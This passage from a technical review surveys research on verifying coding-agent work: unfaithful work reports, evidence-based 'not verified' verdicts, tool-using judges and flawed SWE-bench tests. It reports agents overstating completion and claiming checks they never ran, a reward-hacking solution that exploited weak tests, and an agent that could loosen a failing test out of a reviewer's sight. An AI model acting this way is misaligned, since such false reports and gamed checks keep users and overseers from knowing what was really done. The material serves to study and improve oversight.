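Splitting the work among helpers is a partial remedy. In another experiment with six models and 1,200 runs, requiring helpers raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and the share of defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. The number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183 per 600 runs because fewer reviews were incomplete, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

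A reviewer may read a file without checking it. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form, found nothing wrong and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The researchers suggest that the model recognised a familiar proof and reconstructed it instead of checking the text.

Their method of counting touched files needs no judgment by a model, so a harness could apply it to any reviewer that reads files. The harness would attach to the verdict a list of changed files whose contents never reached the reviewer. The list would show which files the reviewer skipped, but not whether it read the others carefully.

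### Reports from real coding sessions

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, looked for similar problems in ordinary use. They used SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between developers and coding agents on public software projects. To get reliable examples, they selected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They compared each claim with the session records and were able to classify 339.

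Of these, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the work had achieved. In 110 claims, the agent called something complete although a required part was missing. In another 71, it promised behaviour that the code did not provide under some condition, and in 56 it treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked (a few claims fell into two groups). In most of the remaining claims, the agent misreported an observation, credited a result to the wrong object or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation. These figures cover only errors that users noticed and agents admitted, so subtler errors may follow a different pattern.

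In one case, an agent had to update a contributor's pull request, which came from the contributor's fork (a separate copy of the repository). The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch to the server and reported "Done". The user objected that the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent pushed again under the branch name it expected the pull request to use, but the pull request did not change. It eventually discovered that it had been pushing to the main repository instead of the fork. It then pushed the merged changes to the fork and confirmed that the pull request contained them and could be merged cleanly.

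All 225 tests really had passed, and the first push really had happened. A reviewer that looked for evidence of testing and delivery would have found both. To catch the mistake, it would have had to compare the push's destination with the branch the pull request tracked.

Other cases fit the same four states. One agent reported that production was "deployed and healthy", but the health result came from an older version, and the new one had not started. Another ran a code checker, filtered the output down to the number of files checked (236), and reported "All clean". The count showed only that the checker had run, and later validation found a formatting error.

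To estimate how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues also annotated 435 reports from randomly selected sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37.24%). The annotators applied this label only when they had evidence against a claim or could identify an assertion that went beyond the records, so a missing test alone was not enough. All the sessions came from developers who had chosen to publish their logs, so the rate in company projects may differ.

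The researchers then built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to extract the claims from a report and compare each with the preceding transcript. Its instructions are based on patterns in the admitted errors. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

| | Unfaithful claims found | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
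| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |
| Simple question | 59.7% | 78.8% |

So a current model with the transcript can detect most of these claims, and it does considerably better with specific instructions. But the test covered 2,356 claims that the annotators could settle from the records, and in actual use a reviewer will also encounter claims that can't be settled that way.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found contradictions of this kind when coding agents built or improved other agents. The study compared 61 final reports with the record of each build and found that the record contradicted nine of them. All nine were among the 40 reports that claimed completion; the other 21 admitted partial completion or failure. The study did not count a report about testing as false merely because the finished agent later failed on new cases.

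In four of the nine, the agent vouched for code, or a path through the code, that never ran in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output in both example cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. Qwen3.6 called a web-research agent complete and validated, with all its citations in order, even though a check had failed one round earlier, when a judge gave both example cases 5 points out of 100 and reported no matching citations.

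For software tests, skipping the run entirely may be less common than these mismatches. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), which compares four coding agents, reports that Claude Code and Codex ran the test suite before their final message in all 288 steps where the author could read the tool calls. The study as a whole still confirmed 13 overstated claims, so checking only that some tests were run would have caught little in that study.

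### Tying each claim to a record

A reviewer can tell the four states apart if each claim comes with the command that supports it, the command's output, and the version and target it ran on. Yang and colleagues recommend something similar and add that a report should state what remains unchecked. In one of their cases, an agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program and assured the user that it would start normally, but it hung on the user's next attempt. In their corrected version, the agent reports that the plugin started with the stand-in and that it still needs to be checked in the real program.

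Under the audit rule in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), a claim counts as supported only if a relevant command ran successfully on the version of the code that the agent delivered, so tests run before the last edit do not count. Claims about a whole set need evidence for the whole set. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) requires this for criteria that contain words such as "all", "every" or "none".

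Suppose the complete log of the migration shows that the agent ran `pytest tests/unit -q` on the final code, got "212 passed", and then listed the columns. Four possible claims would fare as follows:

| Claim | Evidence in the log | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "The region column is in place" | A list of columns from the right database, made after the migration, includes "region" | Pass |
| "The unit tests pass" | The unit tests passed on the final code | Pass |
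| "The test suite passes" | There is no result for `tests/integration` | Not verified |
| "I ran the full test suite" | The log is complete and contains no run of `tests/integration` | Fail |

The last two claims differ because one is about the software and the other is about what the agent did. The absence of the integration tests from the log shows that the agent did not run them, but it does not show that the software is faulty, since the tests might pass. The conclusion about the agent requires the complete log, because the command might have been cut from a shortened transcript. *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (2026) states the general rule that absence establishes failure only if the observation covered the whole relevant period.

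The harness should supply these records, since it ran the commands and has their output. If the agent writes them from memory, it can repeat the inference that produced the false claim. The harness can also record the code version's identifier before each test run, compare it with that of the delivered version, and keep the full output when the agent asks for only part of it.

The reviewer's explanation needs checking as well as its verdict, because a later reader may rely on a false account of the evidence even when the verdict is correct. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) reports an experiment in which all 122 verdicts that models delivered were correct, but 16 of the responses misreported facts and 11 others went beyond their assigned scope.

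### The "not verified" verdict and the burden of proof

Several recent systems pass a claim only when there is evidence for it, fail it only when there is evidence against it, and otherwise leave it open. *When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* gives the example of a pending payment, which has not succeeded but has not necessarily failed. *FinVerify* (2026), a system for checking financial agents, rejects a claim only when an authoritative check proves a violation. It abstains if only a less reliable check, such as a language model's reading of a text, reports a problem.

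Work that rests on several claims needs a rule for combining them:

- fail if the evidence contradicts any required claim;
- pass if the evidence supports every required claim;
- otherwise, answer "not verified".

A proven fault therefore stands even if another fact is missing, as *AgentEval* (2026) states explicitly. A pass on one claim cannot make up for missing evidence on another. The list of required claims must also contain at least one claim, because otherwise a reviewer that checks nothing would satisfy the rule for a pass. In the migration example, the column was confirmed but the integration tests were not run, so the verdict is "not verified".

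The main objection to this arrangement is that missing evidence does not prove failure, and that a reviewer that requires a record of everything will hold up sound work. In one example from FaithDetector, an agent reported that `npm install` had created the file `package-lock.json`. The transcript showed that the file did not exist beforehand and that the command succeeded in the right folder. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates this file, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards. A reviewer that works this way would require a follow-up check after almost every command. Sheshanarayana and Goli also found that judges that must cite evidence withhold more verdicts when steps are hidden.

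Evidence can be indirect. The reviewer can ask whether the record would probably look different if the claim were false. A successful installation nearly always creates the file, so further proof that the file exists adds little. The unit tests would probably pass whether or not the migration broke the import of customer records, so passing them does little to support a claim about the whole suite.

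"Not verified" is a separate verdict from pass and fail. It doesn't imply that the agent made an error, and it doesn't have to stop the work. For the migration, the reviewer would reply that there is no result for `tests/integration` on the final code. The agent can then run those tests, the reviewer can run them itself if it has the tools, or the user can accept the work without them. That last option may be sensible for a script that somebody will use once and delete.

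A "not verified" verdict fails to help if the software around the reviewer converts it to a pass or a fail. *VeriCUA* (2026) describes a verifier that abstains on unresolved tasks, but a two-way evaluation then counts each abstention as a fail. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* also allows only two answers and marks unresolved criteria as unmet, but it flags the missing evidence so that readers can distinguish these cases from proven failures. Counting "not verified" as a pass would be worse, because it would give the false assurance that the verdict is meant to prevent.

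*Bounded Loops* (2026) argues for a narrower third verdict. A checker may report that it cannot form an opinion only if it was called incorrectly or one of its own reference files is missing. If the agent hands over an empty file, the checker must reject it, because finding nothing to check counts as a result. Otherwise an agent could avoid rejection by supplying no evidence. This concern is fair, but it applies to what the agent had to deliver. If the user asked for a test log and the log is empty, the reviewer can fail the log and still answer "not verified" on whether the software works.

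Some evidence suggests that a strict completion rule need not stall an agent. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose verifier compares each requested result with the record of the call that produced it. The verifier returns "Supported", "Contradicted" or "Unknown" and cites its evidence. A result is marked as delivered only if the verdict is "Supported". Otherwise the system plans again, and if it reaches its limit of 32 decisions, it tells the user what remains unresolved. It still did better than a standard tool-calling agent in all 15 comparisons across four sets of tasks. The system also plans differently and checks every argument, so the verifier's contribution to the gain is unknown.

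The effort of asking for a record also has to be weighed against the trouble a false claim causes when somebody discovers it later. In Yang and colleagues' admitted cases, sorting out the problem took a median of three further user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time, and one case in ten took more than half an hour. These figures exclude false claims that no user challenged and sound reports that a strict reviewer would have checked needlessly, so they do not settle how strict a reviewer should be. A developer can limit the extra work by requiring full records only for claims that decide whether somebody merges, deploys or builds on the work.

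## Reviewers that collect their own evidence

A reviewer with its own tools can run the integration tests that are missing from the migration log, instead of answering "not verified". But it has to choose a suitable check, interpret the result correctly and avoid damaging anything during the check.

### Reading, inspecting and rerunning

A reviewer can read the record, which consists of the transcript and saved outputs. It can inspect the current state by querying files, databases or running services. It can also rerun the work by executing a program or its tests again.

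| | In the migration example | Faults it can reveal | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the record | Find the test commands and their output in the log | Skipped steps, steps in the wrong order, reports that contradict an output | Anything that no tool returned during the run |
| Inspecting the current state | List the table's columns | A missing or wrong result, whatever the agent reported | Skipped or forbidden steps that left no trace |
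| Rerunning | Run `pytest tests -q` on a private copy | Errors that appear only when the program runs | Errors that depend on the original environment |

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* sorts a task's criteria by the most difficult evidence each one requires. A reviewer can check a file's contents from the final state, but needs the record of the run to tell whether the agent looked up the columns before it ran the migration. Establishing where a value came from can be harder still. If a script hard-codes a sales total instead of computing it from the data, the output looks right, and rerunning the script gives the same total. To catch this, the reviewer has to read the script, or change the data and run it again.

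*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts a check as verification only if it happens after the work exists, and only for the property it tests. By this standard, listing the columns before the migration was preparation. Listing them afterwards verifies that the column exists, but not that other software works with it.

### How far a better record helps

The reviewer in Claude Science, Anthropic's assistant for research work, checks claims mainly against existing records. Anthropic says it rereads Claude's recent responses, the approved plan, the saved files and the execution record. It looks for results that Claude reported as computed when no computation ran, values that contradict their source file, and references whose identifier leads to a different article. Claude then corrects the work or explains why a finding does not apply.

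This reviewer doesn't rerun analyses or judge whether the method suited the research question. Suppose a script mistakenly drops every customer without a region and saves an average of 41. If Claude reports 41, the response matches the file and the execution record, so comparing them won't expose the error. The reviewer would have to notice the mistake in the code.

A fuller record can still improve verdicts. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs of agents operating Android apps, and human annotators labelled each run a success or a failure. The judging models saw the actions and some screenshots but could not operate the phone. The table gives the accuracy of two of these models. "Interface data" is a text list of the buttons, fields and other elements on the screen.

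| What the judge received besides the actions | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 full-size screenshots | 87.1% | 83.8% |
| The same, with interface data | 86.7% | 84.1% |
| The same, with the agent's reasoning | 88.8% | 83.8% |
| The same, with both | 89.9% | 84.1% |
| Up to 16 screenshots at 1/4 resolution | 91.2% | 86.5% |
| Up to 48 screenshots at 1/16 resolution | 90.6% | 85.6% |
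| Up to 192 screenshots at 1/64 resolution | 86.6% | 82.3% |

Both models were more accurate with 16 screenshots than with 3, although the total image area was similar. Their accuracy fell when the number was raised to 192. Only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48 screenshots, so the largest setting mostly made the same images harder to read. Adding interface data alone made little difference. Adding the agent's reasoning made GPT-5-mini slightly more accurate, but accuracy combines false passes and false failures, so these figures don't show whether the reasoning also led to more false passes.

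Wang and colleagues also examined runs that at least four of five existing judging methods got wrong. In one, the agent created the requested folder and then opened another location. The judges rejected the run because they relied too heavily on the last screenshot, an error they can correct by using earlier screenshots. In another, the agent typed a note under the right filename but never saved it. The judges approved the run because the name and text were visible in the editor, but checking the folder would have shown that the file did not exist.

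### A verdict built from checks

You and colleagues give a formal description of a reviewer that can take such a look:

aₜ ~ π(· | sₜ)

oₜ = Ω(aₜ)

sₜ₊₁ = u(sₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

ŷ = g(s_T)

Here *sₜ* is what the reviewer has gathered by step *t*, starting with the work and context it was given. The policy π selects the next check, *aₜ*, and Ω is whatever runs the check and returns the result, *oₜ*. The update *u* adds this result to *sₜ*. After *T* steps, *g* turns the accumulated findings into the verdict *ŷ*.

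For the migration, the reviewer might start with the user's request, the agent's report and the log. It first lists the columns and finds "region". It then reads `DATABASE_URL` and finds that it points to a private copy, so it can safely run all the tests there. If two integration tests fail because of the new column, the reviewer returns a fail.

The policy can follow a fixed list of checks or choose each check based on the last result. You et al. require at least one check that obtains evidence, tests a specific point or reassesses a judgment using another check's findings, so several models voting on the same text would not qualify. Even an active reviewer cannot detect a fault that changes neither its initial view nor the results of its checks.

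### The same judges with and without tools

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares models that only read an agent's record with the same models using tools. It has 155 tasks and 516 labelled runs. The search tasks require answers from the web, the data tasks change files or PostgreSQL databases, and the interface tasks involve PowerPoint, Word and Excel documents. For the data and interface tasks, Shi and colleagues replayed the agent's recorded actions to restore the final state so the judge could inspect it.

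Tools raised GPT-5-mini's average F1 from 59.0% to 72.4% and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 64.5% to 77.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, reached 75.1% from the record alone, which was higher than GPT-5-mini's score with tools. Tools improved GPT-5-mini's score by 31 percentage points on PowerPoint tasks but only 2 on database tasks. A reviewer probably can't tell much about the slides from a list of clicks and keystrokes, while the record of a database session often already contains query results.

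F1 treats a successful run as the positive case here, and it hides where the improvement came from. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the error rates were as follows:

| Tasks | False passes, record only → with tools | False alarms, record only → with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 49.8% → 49.3% | 30.5% → 8.6% |
| Databases | 69.8% → 56.6% | 11.4% → 6.4% |
| PowerPoint | 11.1% → 11.1% | 54.0% → 20.6% |
| Word | 38.9% → 27.8% | 25.0% → 16.7% |
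| Excel | 33.3% → 19.3% | 28.1% → 21.1% |
| Broad web searches | 44.3% → 40.6% | 30.2% → 17.4% |
| Deep web searches | 20.6% → 36.1% | 49.3% → 17.4% |

With tools, the model rejected sound work much less often, but it still passed about half of the file tasks that contained faults. On deep searches, which require several linked steps, it passed more faulty items than it did without tools. Tools therefore made this reviewer more useful overall, but its approvals were still unreliable. A user mainly worried about faulty work being passed would have gained much less than the F1 score suggests.

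Shi and colleagues tested four more judging models on three kinds of task. Tools improved 11 of the 12 results. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5 on file tasks, where F1 fell from 69.8% to 62.7%. Results also depended on the software around the model. On broad searches, GPT-5-mini scored 60.8% without tools, 65.9% with tools in the original set-up, and 51.1% in another set-up that made it write out its reasoning before each action.

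Allowing the reviewer more tool-using turns raised F1 in the task groups Shi and colleagues tested, with the largest gains at low turn limits. The best input varied by application. Screenshots worked best for Word, and screenshots combined with the text list of interface elements worked best for Excel. For PowerPoint, the list alone did about as well as the combination.

### Why more reasoning did not reliably help

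GPT-5-mini's overall F1 was 72.4% at low reasoning effort, 76.0% at medium and 73.8% at high. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 77.3% without extended reasoning and 77.1% with it.

The judges' errors suggest an explanation. In the formal description, a reviewer can fail by choosing the wrong check (π), misreading a result (*u*) or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct findings (*g*). DeepSeek-V3.2 seldom chose the wrong tool. On file tasks, about 56% of its errors came from misread outputs and 37% from wrong conclusions. With extended reasoning, those shares became 79% and 21%. On deep searches, extended reasoning lowered the share of misread outputs and raised the share of wrong conclusions, so it changed the mix of errors without consistently reducing them.

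In one case, an agent had to fix a bug in a neural network's code but changed an unrelated line. The judge read the whole file and traced at length how data flowed through it. But reasoning further about the agent's edit led it away from the bug, and it never checked the layer whose input size was wrong. Running the network would probably have exposed the mismatch.

In another case, the agent had to find all files with duplicate content and move them to a new folder, but it left one copy of each in its original location. The judge found all seven duplicate pairs and considered the strict reading of the instruction, which was correct, but then accepted the agent's reading as defensible. The judge had all the evidence it needed, and its extra reasoning led it to excuse the error. Anthropic's permission classifier, described earlier, showed a similar pattern.

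A reviewer that has both the record and tools may also check less carefully. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) tests this on harm caused by agents, using the same model and reasoning budget for every judge. One judge read the transcript and final message, another could query the environment but never saw the transcript, and a third had both. The third gathered less evidence than the second and missed more harm. The transcript judge's verdicts also flipped when the framing of the task changed, while the environment-only judge's verdicts stayed stable. Perhaps a ready-made account makes further checks seem unnecessary. A developer could use two separate judges, or have one reviewer inspect the environment before it reads the agent's account.

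### Turning claims into checks

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the review among six model roles, none of which can pass the work by itself. An ordinary program computes the verdict.

The first role extracts claims from the agent's report and record before any check runs, so the results cannot influence what it looks for. A second role turns the claims into checks. When it writes checks for the final result, it sees only the task and some information about the environment before the run, so the agent can't use its report to narrow the goal. In the migration example, the agent could not replace "nothing breaks" with "the unit tests pass".

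A third role, the critic, looks for flaws in the list of checks. It tries to describe a situation in which every check passes but the claim is false, such as when a new column breaks a colleague's import script. It also tries to describe one in which the claim is true but a check fails, for instance because the check requires a column type that the user never requested. The second role then repairs the list, for up to four rounds in the experiments.

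For each remaining check, one role proposes a procedure, another runs it, and a third reviews whether the procedure tested the right thing and whether the evidence is sufficient. The reviewing role can order another attempt. Each check also has a minimum source of evidence. If the check concerns the delivered files or database, the agent's record cannot settle it. The program then combines the results:

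| Verdict on the final result | When the program gives it |
|---|---|
| Verified | Every required check succeeded on conclusive evidence, at least some of it from the delivered state |
| Supported | Every required check succeeded, but some of the evidence was limited |
| Partial | At least one check was impossible in the captured environment, and the others succeeded |
| Unverified | A check did not finish properly, or all the evidence came from the record |
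| Refuted | Conclusive evidence contradicted a required condition |

Sun and colleagues tested the system on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks for agents. They used 445 existing runs, five for each of 89 tasks, and replayed each run's commands to reconstruct what it had delivered. The verifier then ranked the five runs for each task. The choice of run mattered for only 36 tasks, which had both passing and failing runs. The verifier chose correctly on 30 of these, compared with 24 for a method that used the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to score transcripts.

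The lead is smaller against the best published version of the transcript method, which used a different model and got about 28. The scoring may also favour the new system, because a task counted as correct if any of the top-ranked runs had passed, and runs can tie more easily on verdicts than on finely graded scores.

In two of the six failures, the verifier approved a faulty run because its checks were circular. One agent had to recover a damaged database, and the verifier compared the answer with the database that the agent itself had repaired. In two others, the verifier read the task too literally. One task named three program libraries, and the verifier rejected a sound solution because it also loaded `sys`, a standard part of Python. In the last two, the verifier could not run the decisive checks. One of these checks needed an image-analysis model that did not run in the verifier's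 restricted environment.

Sun and colleagues gave a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, cases that Luna had misjudged, and it corrected some of the errors. In one task, the agent had to find the fifth most similar document to a query. Luna passed the answer after checking it against the agent's own ranking, which was wrong. Terra claimed only that the answer matched the recorded ranking, and gave a verdict of "partial". But Terra, like Luna, wrongly accepted the circular database check and wrongly rejected the solution that loaded `sys`.

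### A rewarded solution that broke the stated condition

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to write a fast program that finds a matrix's dominant eigenvalue and its eigenvector. An eigenvector of a matrix *A* is a vector *v* that the matrix only stretches, so *Av* = λ*v*, where λ is the eigenvalue. The dominant eigenvalue is the one with the largest magnitude. The task required *Av* and λ*v* to agree within a small tolerance.

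For a matrix with *a* and *b* in its first row and *c* and *d* in its second, the agent's program used *v* = (*b*, λ − *a*) whenever *b* was not zero. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but computers store such numbers with limited precision. After testing 4,083 matrices, the verifier found one that broke the program:

a = b = −5.4 × 10²³, c = −0.53, d = 0.93

Here, λ differs from *a* by less than 1. At this size, the numbers the computer can store are about 67 million apart, so it stored λ and *a* as the same number. The program therefore computed λ − *a* = 0 and returned the vector (−1, 0). The second component of *Av* is 0.53, but that of λ*v* is 0, which violates the task's condition. Another standard formula for the eigenvector gives an acceptable answer on the same matrix.

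The benchmark had rewarded the solution. Its correctness tests used only one random matrix of each size, and its speed test generated 100 more of each size without checking the answers. The verifier saved the failing matrix, so anyone can repeat the calculation without trusting the model's opinion.

Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent exploited a weakness in the scoring. The faulty formula had failed the agent's own stress test on a 2 × 2 matrix, but the agent kept it in the delivered program. An agent that overlooked the failure would have delivered the same file, so the case is better evidence of a faulty solution than of an attempt to cheat.

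### When a later check can mislead

Suppose the migration agent also had to email the other teams about the new column. The database contains no trace of the email, and sending it again as a test would bother the recipients. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* treats a sent message as something only the record can show, though in practice a sent-mail folder or a mail server's log may also help. A response that shows the server accepted the message supports "I sent the email", but not "the other teams have read it". Sun and colleagues' rules are too strict for tasks whose only evidence is the recorded response, because those tasks would remain "unverified" even if the agent had done everything right.

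A database may change between the run and the review. If another team restores last night's copy, the "region" column disappears, although the agent's report was true when it wrote it. Or the column may be there because a colleague added it before the agent began. *Task-State Governance* (2026) therefore requires evidence that the agent made the change, not just that the desired state exists. For the migration, the harness could save the column list and Alembic's version number immediately before and after the command. A later query would show only whether the column exists now. In *VeriCUA*, the harness labels the type and source of each observation, which helps keep these kinds of evidence separate.

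A test may also pass only on the reviewer's machine, perhaps because it has a newer library installed or uses a database that already contains the column. The reviewer should report the code version, library versions and database it used, and run the tests in a copy of the original environment if one exists. Even a copy may stop working. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues had to leave out two Terminal-Bench tasks because a server that supplied necessary software no longer existed.

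Some checks change what they are meant to examine. Running the integration tests on the shared staging database could cause the damage that the reviewer is supposed to prevent. Some test suites also apply missing migrations when they start. If this one does, the tests could add the missing column and then pass, and a reviewer that lists the columns afterwards would wrongly credit the agent with adding it. Running `alembic upgrade head` again is less risky if the version table is current, but it doesn't show that the column exists. Alembic would find no migrations to run and finish without an error even if somebody had since deleted the column by hand.

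The reviewer should therefore inspect the original state first and run the tests on a disposable copy. From the copy, the reviewer can learn whether the company's test suite still passes, but not whether a colleague's import script still works, because other teams' programs do not use the copy.

### Time and access

Checking can take longer than doing the work. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, a run took about 3 minutes to produce and tens of minutes to verify. The transcript method needed about five comparisons per task, each taking seconds. When the verifier instead gave the agent feedback during the work, the agent completed 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63, but took about ten times as long. The agent without the verifier did not get the same amount of computation, so some of the gain may have come from the extra computation rather than the feedback.

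A reviewer can save time by starting with the evidence that is easiest to get. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reviewer that checks earlier screenshots if it lacks clear evidence, and queries hidden state, such as file attributes, only if the screenshots don't answer the question. A different system, also called *VeriCUA*, marks each check as satisfied, violated or unresolved, then uses a limited number of probes to investigate the unresolved ones. The reviewer may, however, stop at evidence that only looks sufficient, as the judges did with the unsaved note.

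A reviewer that uses tools also needs limits on its permissions. A model that only reads a transcript can return a wrong verdict, but one with a command shell can also delete files or follow hostile instructions it finds in them. You et al. recommend limiting the reviewer's tools and external actions, setting explicit stopping rules, and passing cases to a person when the reviewer cannot settle them safely. Sun et al. cut off network access for the roles that gathered evidence, partly so that a check of past work would not query a remote system that had since changed.

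For the migration, the reviewer could use a database account that can list columns but not change them, and have full access only to a disposable copy. The database should enforce that limit, because a model can ignore an instruction not to write.

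## What a model reviewer cannot settle

With the full log, a read-only database account and a private copy for running tests, the migration's reviewer can answer most questions about what the agent did. But it cannot tell whether the user wanted sales regions or delivery regions in the new column, or whether the finance team's month-end report will run. More tools would not help, because only the user knows which regions they meant and the report has not run yet.

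### What would remove each limit

| What the reviewer does not know | In the migration example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A step or result outside its view | Did the integration tests run on the final code? | The full log, or a new test run |
| What the user meant, or whether the goal was right | Which kind of region does the user want? | The user's answer |
| Whether the record is genuine and complete | Did "212 passed" come from this run? | A harness that captures outputs itself and sends every relevant action to review |
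| An effect that lies in the future | Will the month-end report still work? | Waiting until the end of the month |

Showing a reviewer more evidence is enough when the answer exists but the reviewer has not seen it. For example, Mohammadi's judge caught every refund issued without an eligibility check once it could read the agent's steps. The judge also missed invented promises, and showing it more would not help with those because they were already in its prompt.

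A reviewer cannot learn from a log what the user wanted but never said. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from DA-Code, a test of data-science agents. The task is to report purchase statistics by device and gender, following a template. The agent reports one average as 400.75, the answer key has 400.7475035663338, and the benchmark marks the agent wrong. The task does not mention rounding. A reviewer could recompute the average correctly and still not know whether the user wanted it rounded. Trębacz and colleagues found that stronger models are better at working out what users intend. Even a good guess can be wrong, though, and asking the user usually takes one message.

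Once the user has answered, later reviewers can use the answer in the transcript. Whether the goal was right is harder to settle. For example, a customer with offices in two regions does not fit into one "region" column. The reviewer can point this out, but the company has to decide whether it matters.

A reviewer also cannot judge an action that never reaches it. OpenAI's Auto-review receives only requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that it can therefore miss what an agent does inside. For example, the migration agent could loosen an integration test that the new column breaks, and the reviewer would receive no request. Catching this requires a separate review of the changed files.

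A reviewer also cannot be certain where a record came from. Test results in a project file, for example, may be left over from an earlier run. The reviewer can check whether the results are plausible, but only the surrounding system can guarantee their source, by capturing each command's output as it runs.

If the finance team's script for the month-end report runs on the first of the month, the reviewer has to wait until then to learn whether the migration broke it. Before then, the reviewer can look for the script, ask the team to try it early, or check that the migration can be reversed. These steps reduce the risk or the damage, but they do not settle whether the scheduled run will work.

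### When the acceptance test is wrong

Developers often use a criterion that a program can check, such as "all tests pass", instead of judging what the user meant. The reviewer then only has to confirm that the work meets the criterion. But a criterion can reject sound work or accept faulty work, and even a careful selection process leaves many such errors.

SWE-bench is a widely used test of coding agents. Each task pairs the description of a real problem in an open-source project with tests from the developers' own fix. The agent receives the description and the code but not the tests, and it succeeds only if its change passes every test. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of those 500. OpenAI's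 *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had recommended as the replacement for Verified.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks examined | 138 of 500, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts | All 731 public tasks screened, 286 of them examined closely |
| Faulty tasks | 59.4% of the 138 | 27.4% of the 731 according to AI investigators and a researcher, 34.1% according to engineers |
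| OpenAI's conclusion | Stop reporting scores | About 30% of tasks are broken; recommendation withdrawn |

For its audit, OpenAI selected tasks that a model had failed. Models tend to fail tasks with faulty tests, so the 59.4% does not apply to all 500 tasks. It corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) likewise treats the audit as evidence of how tests go wrong, not of how often they do.

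In 35.5% of the audited Verified tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution with another function name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests required extra functionality. One task described a missing root in a mathematical function, but its tests were written for a change that fixed three problems, so models that fixed only the described problem failed.

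A model can pass such tests for the wrong reason. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

The scores on SWE-bench Pro also imply that some passes are not evidence of a correct fix. Frontier models had reached a pass rate of 80.3% on the public tasks. If about 30% of those tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed some of the broken ones, and these passes make up at least a tenth of all the public tasks. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. This was the engineers' most common choice of main fault for 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI investigators and the researcher found it in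 only 4.1%.

*Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a weak test of this kind from Verified. An incomplete change to Django, a framework for websites, passes every test because the tests check only how one function escapes special characters. Other code that processes web addresses depends on that function and also needs a change, but no test runs it. How often this happens is uncertain. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems on Verified, in which an average of 7.8% of passing solutions were incorrect.

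Stricter tests give a higher figure, but they also introduce errors. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method that generates plausible wrong solutions and adds tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 solutions that had passed before, or 19.8%. But for 53 of the 500 tasks, the method at first added tests tied to details of how the developers' fix behaved, and the researchers had to revise or remove them. The 19.8% therefore depends on the remaining new tests being correct.

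*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) loosens tests that two judges considered too demanding and regrades existing solutions that had failed. On the flagged tasks, 64 to 72% of these solutions then passed, compared with 32% on tasks that neither judge had flagged. Some of the new passes may be wrong, since a looser test also lets more faults through.

These errors carry over to reviewers. A reviewer that trusts the test result will reject the diagram tool because its function is named differently. If another reviewer reads the code and correctly approves the tool, a tester who treats the benchmark's result as the truth will record a false pass. Weak tests lead to false passes, for example when the migration breaks the import script and no test covers that script.

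### The chance of a fault after a pass

Even with a sound criterion, a pass only lowers the chance of a fault. How far depends on three numbers: the share of runs that are faulty (*f*), the reviewer's recall (*r*) and its false-alarm rate (*a*). The reviewer passes a share 1 − *r* of the faulty runs and 1 − *a* of the sound ones, so the chance that a passed run is faulty is

f(1 − r) / [f(1 − r) + (1 − f)(1 − a)]

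If 5% of 10,000 runs are faulty, there are 500 faulty runs and 9,500 sound ones. Mohammadi's reply-only judge had an overall recall of 0.613 and a false-alarm rate of 0.330. At those rates, it would pass about 194 faulty runs and 6,365 sound ones, so about 3% of the runs it passed would be faulty. The step judge, with a recall of 0.857 and no false alarms, would pass about 72 faulty runs and all 9,500 sound ones, which lowers that share to about 0.75%.

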